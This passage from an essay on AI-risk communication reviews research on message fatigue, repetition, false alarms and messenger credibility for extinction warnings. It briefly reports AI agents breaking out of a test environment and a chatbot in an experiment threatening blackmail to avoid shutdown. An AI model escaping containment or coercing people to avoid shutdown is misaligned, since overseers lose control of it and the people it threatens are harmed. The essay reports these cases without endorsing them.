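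Something that has happened is easier to believe than a forecast, and it gives people who have followed the subject something new. But the break-in may not fully explain the second script's effect, because Engagious made other changes too. It admitted that the dangers sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that AI is dehumanising. Engagious also reports no group sizes, and people in a focus group can influence one another. A proper test would give the same script to two randomly assigned groups and include the break-in for only one of them.

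Campaigners who use such an incident also need to describe it accurately. Agents that break out of a test environment show that developers can lose control of a system for a time, but not that the system could kill everyone. A campaigner who treats the first as proof of the second gives a sceptical listener a good reason to dismiss both.

### Making a distant danger feel close

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels to someone. An event can feel remote because it is far off in time or place, because it seems unlikely, or because it happens to other people. Job losses feel closer than extinction in most of these respects. Campaigners can talk about jobs instead, or try to make extinction feel closer.

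Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system to do this for other policy risks. Each participant first described their circumstances, and the system used the answers to write the opening of a story about that person's life, such as a morning when a cyberattack on satellites stops card payments. The participant continued the story for six or seven minutes, with optional phrase suggestions from the system. Other participants read an expert's story on the same topic, or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

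The table shows the advantage of the personal stories in standard deviations. The experiment on science funding had 1,007 participants, and the one on satellites had 894.

| Topic and comparison | How close the risk felt | Support for policies to address it |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, compared with an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
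| Satellite attacks, compared with an expert's story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attacks, compared with unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed support for policies on satellites much more than support for policies on science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firm opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites. In the science funding experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the subject and barely changed among the rest.

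If the same is true of AI, vivid extinction warnings will work best on people who have heard few of them. As the public forms firmer opinions, later warnings will change fewer minds, even if nobody is bored or distressed. Campaigners could easily mistake this for fatigue, but a rest from the subject wouldn't help people with firm opinions, who need new evidence or a specific request.

Participants' complaints suggest two problems with using this approach for extinction. Some found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and extinction is far more extreme. Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. A parent who imagines losing their child to a rogue AI may come away frightened but no clearer about what legislators should do. A story about AI would therefore need a believable chain of events and a clear point where a law could have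 changed the outcome.

Participants also wrote much of the story themselves, which may have helped, whereas the parents only read their letters from the future. But Ashkinaze and colleagues questioned the participants immediately afterwards, so the effect may not have lasted.

### Leading with proximate harms or stating the danger plainly

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children because politicians seldom regulate an industry unless voters care about the issue. Apart from the ranking, their best evidence is Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement of May 2023 and the international AI safety summit that November. They rose in August 2025, when the press reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Some people may have searched for regulation only because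 the reports mentioned it, and the researchers accept that search data are a limited guide to lasting interest.

They also argue that concern about present harms can lead to laws that reduce the risk of catastrophe. A legislator who wants to protect teenagers from chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The same rules could later help with more dangerous systems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a British example. After the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who had seen harmful material on Instagram, public pressure helped produce the Online Safety Act, and the government later extended the act to AI chatbots. But this example was chosen after it had succeeded, and the essay calls the overlap with rules on frontier AI its "least proven" claim.

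Soares made the opposing case in a 2025 essay on courage in speaking about AI danger. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker. If campaigners sound embarrassed about extinction or hide it behind a more respectable concern, people will conclude that the belief is embarrassing. People are more likely to take it seriously if campaigners state it plainly, as a sensible view that many experts share. On this account, years of warnings might have failed because they were hedged, and the answer would be to speak more plainly about extinction rather than switch to other harms.

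Soares relied mostly on his own experience of such conversations. None of the studies above compared a confident extinction warning with a hesitant one, so they don't test his claim directly. Some evidence from politics is encouraging. ControlAI, a campaign group with three staff on the project, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophe. Coxon's blunt warning also got a quick response in Congress.

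Supporters of proximate harms can reply that a politician in a private meeting has time to ask questions, while most voters do not. The founder who wrote the British essay accepts that talking about extinction works with parliamentarians but would still avoid it with the public. Coxon's post did reach the public, but few people noticed many other extinction warnings, so its success alone is a poor reason to choose that strategy.

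The strongest objection to leading with proximate harms is that people may demand the wrong laws. Someone who joins a campaign because AI threatens their job has no particular reason to want limits on the training of superintelligence. The ratings below are judgements, not experimental findings.

| Policy | Why someone worried about jobs or children might want it | Effect on the risk of extinction |
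|---|---|---|
| Age limits on companion chatbots | They protect children directly | Almost none |
| Retraining and wage support | They soften the effect of losing a job | Almost none |
| Compulsory reporting of AI incidents | It reveals chatbots that harm their users | Some, if companies must also report losses of control |
| Safety tests before release | They could catch products that are unsafe for children | Some, if a regulator can block a dangerous system, though not if the danger arises before release |
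| A halt to training more powerful systems | It might slow the loss of jobs | Potentially large, if other countries take part |

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that a campaign about present harms could stall after winning something shallow, such as age restrictions, and they want campaigners to keep linking each harm to the need for wider rules. This is hard because a parent who has won an age limit may reasonably feel that the job is done.

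In its first round, however, Engagious found that people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Campaigners who want those policies may not need to convince anyone that extinction is likely. The six did not include a halt to development. A halt would cost far more, and people who worry only about jobs might prefer a cheaper way to protect jobs.

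Which harms a campaigner talks about should therefore depend on the law they want. For safety tests or incident reports, immediate harms are a sensible place to start, and an honest campaigner can still mention extinction. For a halt or a treaty, the extinction danger is the main reason to accept the drawbacks, and leaving it out would make the demand look excessive. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning both does little to reduce concern about either. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

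Engagious combined the two by presenting current harms first and catastrophe second, but it never tried the reverse order. A researcher could give 1,000 people a warning about jobs, another 1,000 a warning about extinction, and a third 1,000 both, then ask each group a month later which policies they supported. Suppose the jobs warning raised support for retraining from 50% to 60% and support for a halt from 30% to 31%, while the extinction warning left support for retraining at 50% and raised support for a halt from 30% to 36%. The jobs warning would have changed more minds, but a campaigner who wanted a halt should still choose the extinction warning.

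## Deciding who should warn and how often

Repeating a message usually makes it more persuasive at first and less persuasive later, but the turning point varies so much between studies that nobody can say how many extinction warnings are too many. The speaker matters from the first warning, because people who distrust the speaker have a reason to reject it.

### How repetition helps and then hurts

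In experiments that the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published in 1979, students heard the same argument up to five times in a row. Agreement rose with moderate repetition and then fell. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?* describes the second experiment, in which 193 students listened to a case for increasing their university's funding. The pattern was the same whether students heard a version in which tuition stayed the same or one in which it rose by $70 a quarter.

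The students also spent three minutes writing down what they had thought while listening. Those who heard the message three times raised fewer objections than those who heard it once, but objections rose again among those who heard it five times, and students' minds wandered more with each repetition. The number of arguments they remembered was almost unrelated to how much they agreed. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions give people time to appreciate an argument, while too many make them bored or resentful, so they look for faults.

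The students heard every repetition in one sitting, whereas most people hear extinction warnings weeks or months apart. Advertising research covers more exposures, but it doesn't give a firm number either. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that attitudes were most favourable after about ten exposures in experiments. WARC, a marketing research service, describes later work by Jennifer Lee Burton and colleagues, who think the usual plan of three to ten exposures is out of date, partly because people now see much more media. Extinction warnings are also more upsetting than advertisements and, if true, much more important.

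Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*, found that people examined a repeated message more carefully when the subject affected them personally, and less carefully when it didn't. For people who think AI could affect their own families, repetition should therefore help campaigners with strong arguments and hurt those with weak ones.

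Repetition can also make a change in attitude last. In an older experiment, people heard a message once or five times, from a speaker with high or low credibility. Four weeks later, the change had lasted better among those who heard the message five times, particularly if the speaker was credible. Repeating a warning may therefore help a trusted scientist more than a distrusted executive.

### Measuring message fatigue

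In 2017 the communication researchers So, Kim and Cohen published a questionnaire to measure message fatigue, or weariness with repeated, similar messages. It covers four feelings about the messages: that there have been too many (overexposure), that they repeat one another (redundancy), that they are exhausting, and that they are boring. *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, a study of public support for testing sewage for the coronavirus, used an adapted version that included the statement "Messages about COVID-19 are all beginning to sound the same to me." A pollster could easily replace COVID-19 with AI extinction.

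So and colleagues gave their questionnaire to 412 people who had heard messages about safe sex and 396 who had heard messages about obesity. People who scored higher for fatigue were more annoyed by the messages and avoided them more. When people in the obesity group read a new message, the most fatigued paid less attention to it and argued with it more. Inattention and arguing are different kinds of resistance, and a campaigner who counts clicks will notice the first but may miss the people who read the whole warning and became more opposed to it.

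The average link between fatigue and these unwanted results is modest. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) combined 18 studies of 24,236 people and found a correlation of −0.25, so fatigue accounts for about 6% of the variation in how people responded. The link was much stronger in some studies than in others, and the researchers could not explain why.

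It is also unclear how much of the fatigue comes from repetition. *No more messages*, a 2025 review of 35 studies of health messages, found that heavier exposure was linked to more fatigue, but only seven of the studies were experiments. Smokers and drinkers reported more fatigue with warnings about their habits. They may have heard more of these warnings, or may call them tiresome because they don't want to stop. An AI investor might say they are sick of extinction warnings for a similar reason.

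Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, surveyed the same Americans twice about vaccine messages. In the second survey, people who reported seeing more messages were more fatigued, as the fatigue claim predicts. But people who had reported seeing more messages in the first survey were less fatigued in the second. People who are interested in a subject may see more about it without growing tired of it. The result is uncertain because only 305 of the 601 people answered the second survey, and the most fatigued may have been more likely to drop out.

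The review also found some evidence about which messages tire people. In one study, controlling language increased fatigue. In another, hope and pride were linked to less fatigue and sadness to more, while fear made no significant difference. Heavy exposure to official sources, but not unofficial ones, was linked to more fatigue. These results come from single studies of health messages, so they are ideas for AI campaigners to test rather than rules to follow. They suggest that telling people "you must act now" could tire them faster than an explanation that leaves them a choice.

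### The example of "pandemic fatigue"

Politicians can act on the belief that the public is fatigued before anyone has measured whether it is. Reicher and Drury, in *Pandemic fatigue?*, describe how people in Britain used the idea of fatigue in March 2020 as a reason to delay the first coronavirus restrictions. It came up again in October as a reason to delay a short lockdown that the government's scientific advisers had requested, and in December as a reason to relax the rules for Christmas.

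Reicher and Drury, two psychologists who advised the government, objected in January 2021 that the public was mostly not tired of the rules. About 90% or more of people kept their distance, wore masks and followed hygiene advice most of the time. People thought others were breaking the rules because the news reports house parties but not quiet evenings at home. Michie and West (2020), in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19*, had also seen no decline in British compliance that could be called fatigue.

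The main exception was self-isolation, which only about 18% of infected people and their contacts managed. Reicher and Drury blamed practical problems, since people who isolate need an income, enough space and someone to bring them food. During the first lockdown, the poorest people were three times less likely to isolate than the richest, although they were just as motivated. In New York, where the city offered money, hotel rooms and pet care, up to 95% complied. An official who attributed the low British figure to fatigue might have tried to increase people's motivation when they needed sick pay.

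Results from other countries are more mixed. In 2021 Anna Petherick and colleagues published an analysis of 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries, collected between April and November 2020. They adjusted for how strict each government's rules were and rated each behaviour on a five-point scale.

| Behaviour | Change after five to six months | Change after seven to eight months |
|---|---|---|
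| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

People were following the advice on distancing less while wearing masks more. ContagionLive's *Drop in Adherence to Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Reflects Pandemic Fatigue* reported the same split in the United States, where the share of people avoiding restaurants fell from 87.3% to 65.8% while mask wearing rose from 39.2% to 88.6%. If people had simply tired of the subject, both should have fallen. A better explanation is that wearing a mask soon becomes a habit, while staying away from friends gets harder. Petherick and colleagues did not try to establish the causes, and fatigue may still explain part of the decline in distancing.

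Later evidence shows that pandemic fatigue did exist. Lilleholt, Zettler and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale*, measured it directly in surveys with 34,582 responses from Denmark and Germany. They separated being tired of hearing about the virus from being tired of following the rules. Fatigue rose between October 2020 and March 2021 but had fallen by September. People who were more fatigued followed the advice less. In an experiment with 1,584 people, making participants feel less motivated reduced their intention to follow it.

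Reicher and Drury were therefore right that officials had diagnosed fatigue too quickly, though fatigue was real in at least two countries. The same mistake is easy to make about AI. If few people write to a legislator after an extinction warning, they may be tired of the subject or may not know what to ask for. A campaigner can easily find out which by giving some of them a draft letter.

### False alarms and tornado warnings

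People may also stop responding because earlier warnings didn't come true. Tornado warnings are a useful comparison, since about three quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by Simmons and Sutter, compared areas with different shares of false alarms between 1986 and 2004. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. This suggests that people had learned to ignore warnings, but Simmons and Sutter only had data on deaths and injuries, not on who took shelter.

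Surveys disagree on whether the local share of false alarms predicts how people respond to tornado warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), interviewed people within a month of a real tornado warning. The local share of false alarms predicted whether they had protected themselves, but not how common they thought false alarms were. Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found that the local share did not predict protective action. Respondents overestimated how accurate the warnings were.

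The confusion arises partly because people define a false alarm differently. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. Someone who sees a violent storm and hears of a tornado in the next county may feel the warning was right.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes a controlled experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. The researchers could vary how often the advice was wrong, which is impossible with real tornadoes. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the 354 participants showed a moderate cry-wolf effect and that warnings worked best when they included a probability.

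False alarms can also upset people without making them safer. Nautilus describes the town of Carnation, where an emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident, Becker, leaves town every Wednesday to avoid the test siren. If it sounded for real, she would still panic, but she would wait to find out whether the alarm was true.

### What a quiet year does to a forecaster's reputation

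Extinction warnings are at a disadvantage to tornado warnings because the public can only see them fail or remain undecided. People who survive a tornado can credit the forecaster, but nobody will be left to do so after an extinction.

How much trust a forecaster should lose after a miss depends on what they predicted. Imagine 100 forecasters, 50 of them reliable, who each predict that something will happen by a certain date. Reliable forecasters miss 30% of the time and unreliable ones 90%, so 15 reliable and 45 unreliable forecasters will be wrong. If all you know about a forecaster is that they missed once, the chance that they are reliable falls from 50% to 25% (15 in 60). After a second miss, it falls to 10%.

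A forecaster can also regain trust after one wrong prediction. If the next one is right, the chance that they are reliable rises from 25% to 70%, because unreliable forecasters are rarely right.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, spread evenly over the ten years. If the forecast is right, there is a 99% chance that nothing will happen in the first year, compared with 100% if the danger doesn't exist. A quiet year is almost equally likely in both cases, so it tells us very little about whether the forecaster is reliable.

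| Forecast | What happens | Chance the forecaster is reliable (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe will happen by a named date | The date passes | 25% |
| The same, made twice | Both dates pass | 10% |
| 20% chance within a year | A quiet year | 44.4% |
| 10% chance within a decade | A quiet year | 49.7% |
| 10% chance within a decade | A quiet decade | 47.4% |

The 20% row resembles a real forecast. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that AI would kill people or badly disrupt normal life within a year. If neither happens by November 2027, Shlegeris should lose a little trust, but much less than someone who had said that one of them definitely would.

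Listeners may not make that distinction. Someone who hears "AI could kill everyone within ten years" may remember it as "AI will kill everyone soon" and then treat each quiet year as a failed prediction. On the figures above, they would cut their trust to 25% when the evidence justified almost no change. The campaigner can reduce this risk by giving the probability and the period in every warning, and by saying in advance that a quiet year is the most likely result.

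A sceptic can fairly complain that a forecast is almost impossible to test if a quiet decade barely counts against it. Forecasts about AI's progress are easier to check. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that an AI system will match the abilities of an AI company's researchers some time in 2027. If that happens, the group will deserve more trust on the speed of AI progress, but it won't show that such a system would kill anyone.

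### The charge that warnings are a sales pitch

When the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone, some people take it as advertising. Communication professor Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies worth a trillion dollars need investors to believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and says a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product.

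Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* cites OpenAI head Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Whatever he meant, people who remember the remark have a reason to doubt his later warnings.

The charge is weaker against people who have sacrificed something to speak, such as Jacob Coxon and Geoffrey Hinton, who both gave up their jobs. Coxon wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt". Scientists who have never worked for an AI company have no product to sell, although some depend on donors who care about extinction. Wennerberg makes a similar point about Stop AI, a protest group whose members have been arrested for chaining themselves to OpenAI's gates. People may think the protesters are mad, but nobody doubts that they mean it. Wennerberg thinks safety researchers' calm, clinical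 language makes them seem insincere, because most people who expected to die soon would be terrified.

A speaker who has made sacrifices to give a warning is probably sincere, but the sacrifices are weak evidence that the warning is accurate, since people also make them for mistaken beliefs. An outside expert who explains the argument may therefore persuade more people than a protester who has suffered for it. A researcher could test this by giving several groups the same warning, attributed to a different speaker for each group.

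Polls offer only indirect evidence about whom the public would believe. Politico asked in a September 2026 survey whether AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, so the results don't show whether respondents think the leaders are right or would trust a scientist more. The fears of AI company heads did not persuade the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups, so campaigners trying to reach conservatives probably need a different messenger.

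Trust also matters after the first warning. Lilleholt and colleagues found that people with more trust in institutions had less pandemic fatigue, one of the strongest links among the attitudes they measured. The surveys don't prove that trust prevented fatigue, because people tired of the rules may have lost trust in the officials who made them.

### Online creators as messengers

AI safety groups have started paying people audiences already know. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* described the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for about a dozen experienced creators, including one who used to make videos about romance novels. The fellows had to devote 60% of their content during the programme to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 projects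 of this kind.

Creators can reach more people. ControlAI's own YouTube videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. An episode of the science channel SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Many of those viewers had probably heard few extinction warnings, so they are unlikely to be tired of them. Creators also explain the subject in their own words, which should make the warnings less repetitive for people who see several.

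View counts don't show whether anyone believed the video, and paid creators are open to much the same suspicion as company executives. Hank Green, who hosted the sponsored SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers may trust someone who openly admits doubt, but they could also reasonably ask why he made the video. Campaigners can reduce that suspicion by having creators disclose the payment and leaving them free to disagree.

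Competition for views can also encourage exaggeration. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot threatened blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. It then drew 10 million views. Viewers who felt misled by the new title may be slower to click on the next warning, an effect that one video's view count doesn't measure.

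### A trial of repeated warnings

Nobody appears to have tested how people respond to repeated AI extinction warnings over weeks or months. A researcher could do so with a weekly newsletter of several short stories, randomly assigning readers to see one, four or 12 extinction warnings among the stories over 12 weeks. Readers assigned several warnings would get either the same one each time or a new one with different evidence and a different speaker, making five groups in all. Everyone would get a warning in week 12, so that every group had seen one equally recently.

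In week 13, every newsletter would include the same new story about AI extinction, and the researcher would record who clicked on it. This measures avoidance by what people do. The analysis would include people who had stopped opening the newsletter or cancelled it, because leaving them out would hide the most fatigued readers. The invented results below show how to interpret the clicks.

| One warning | Four identical | Four varied | 12 identical | 12 varied | Likely explanation |
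|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 24% | 25% | 18% | 25% | People tire of the same message, so campaigners should vary it |
| 25% | 23% | 23% | 18% | 18% | People tire of the subject, so campaigners should warn less often |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Twelve warnings in 12 weeks do not make people avoid the subject |

The researcher would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 5,500 in all, to have a good chance of detecting a drop from 25% to 20%. A major event could still spoil the comparison. If a resignation like Coxon's dominated the news in week six, people assigned to one warning might hear dozens elsewhere.

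Clicks alone also can't show why people lost interest, because some readers will skip the new story if they think they already know enough. The researcher should therefore also give participants So and colleagues' questionnaire, ask how likely they think extinction is, and offer them an easy way to contact a legislator. If people who received 12 warnings clicked less but contacted legislators more, the warnings would have succeeded. If they clicked less, reported more fatigue and didn't contact legislators, that would be the first direct evidence for the fatigue claim.

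The researcher could then send no warnings for two months and repeat the test. If fatigue with AI warnings faded within months, as pandemic fatigue did, a campaigner could let an audience rest and then warn them again. A second trial could keep the number of warnings at four and vary only the speaker, to find out whether people tire of a company executive sooner than of an independent scientist.
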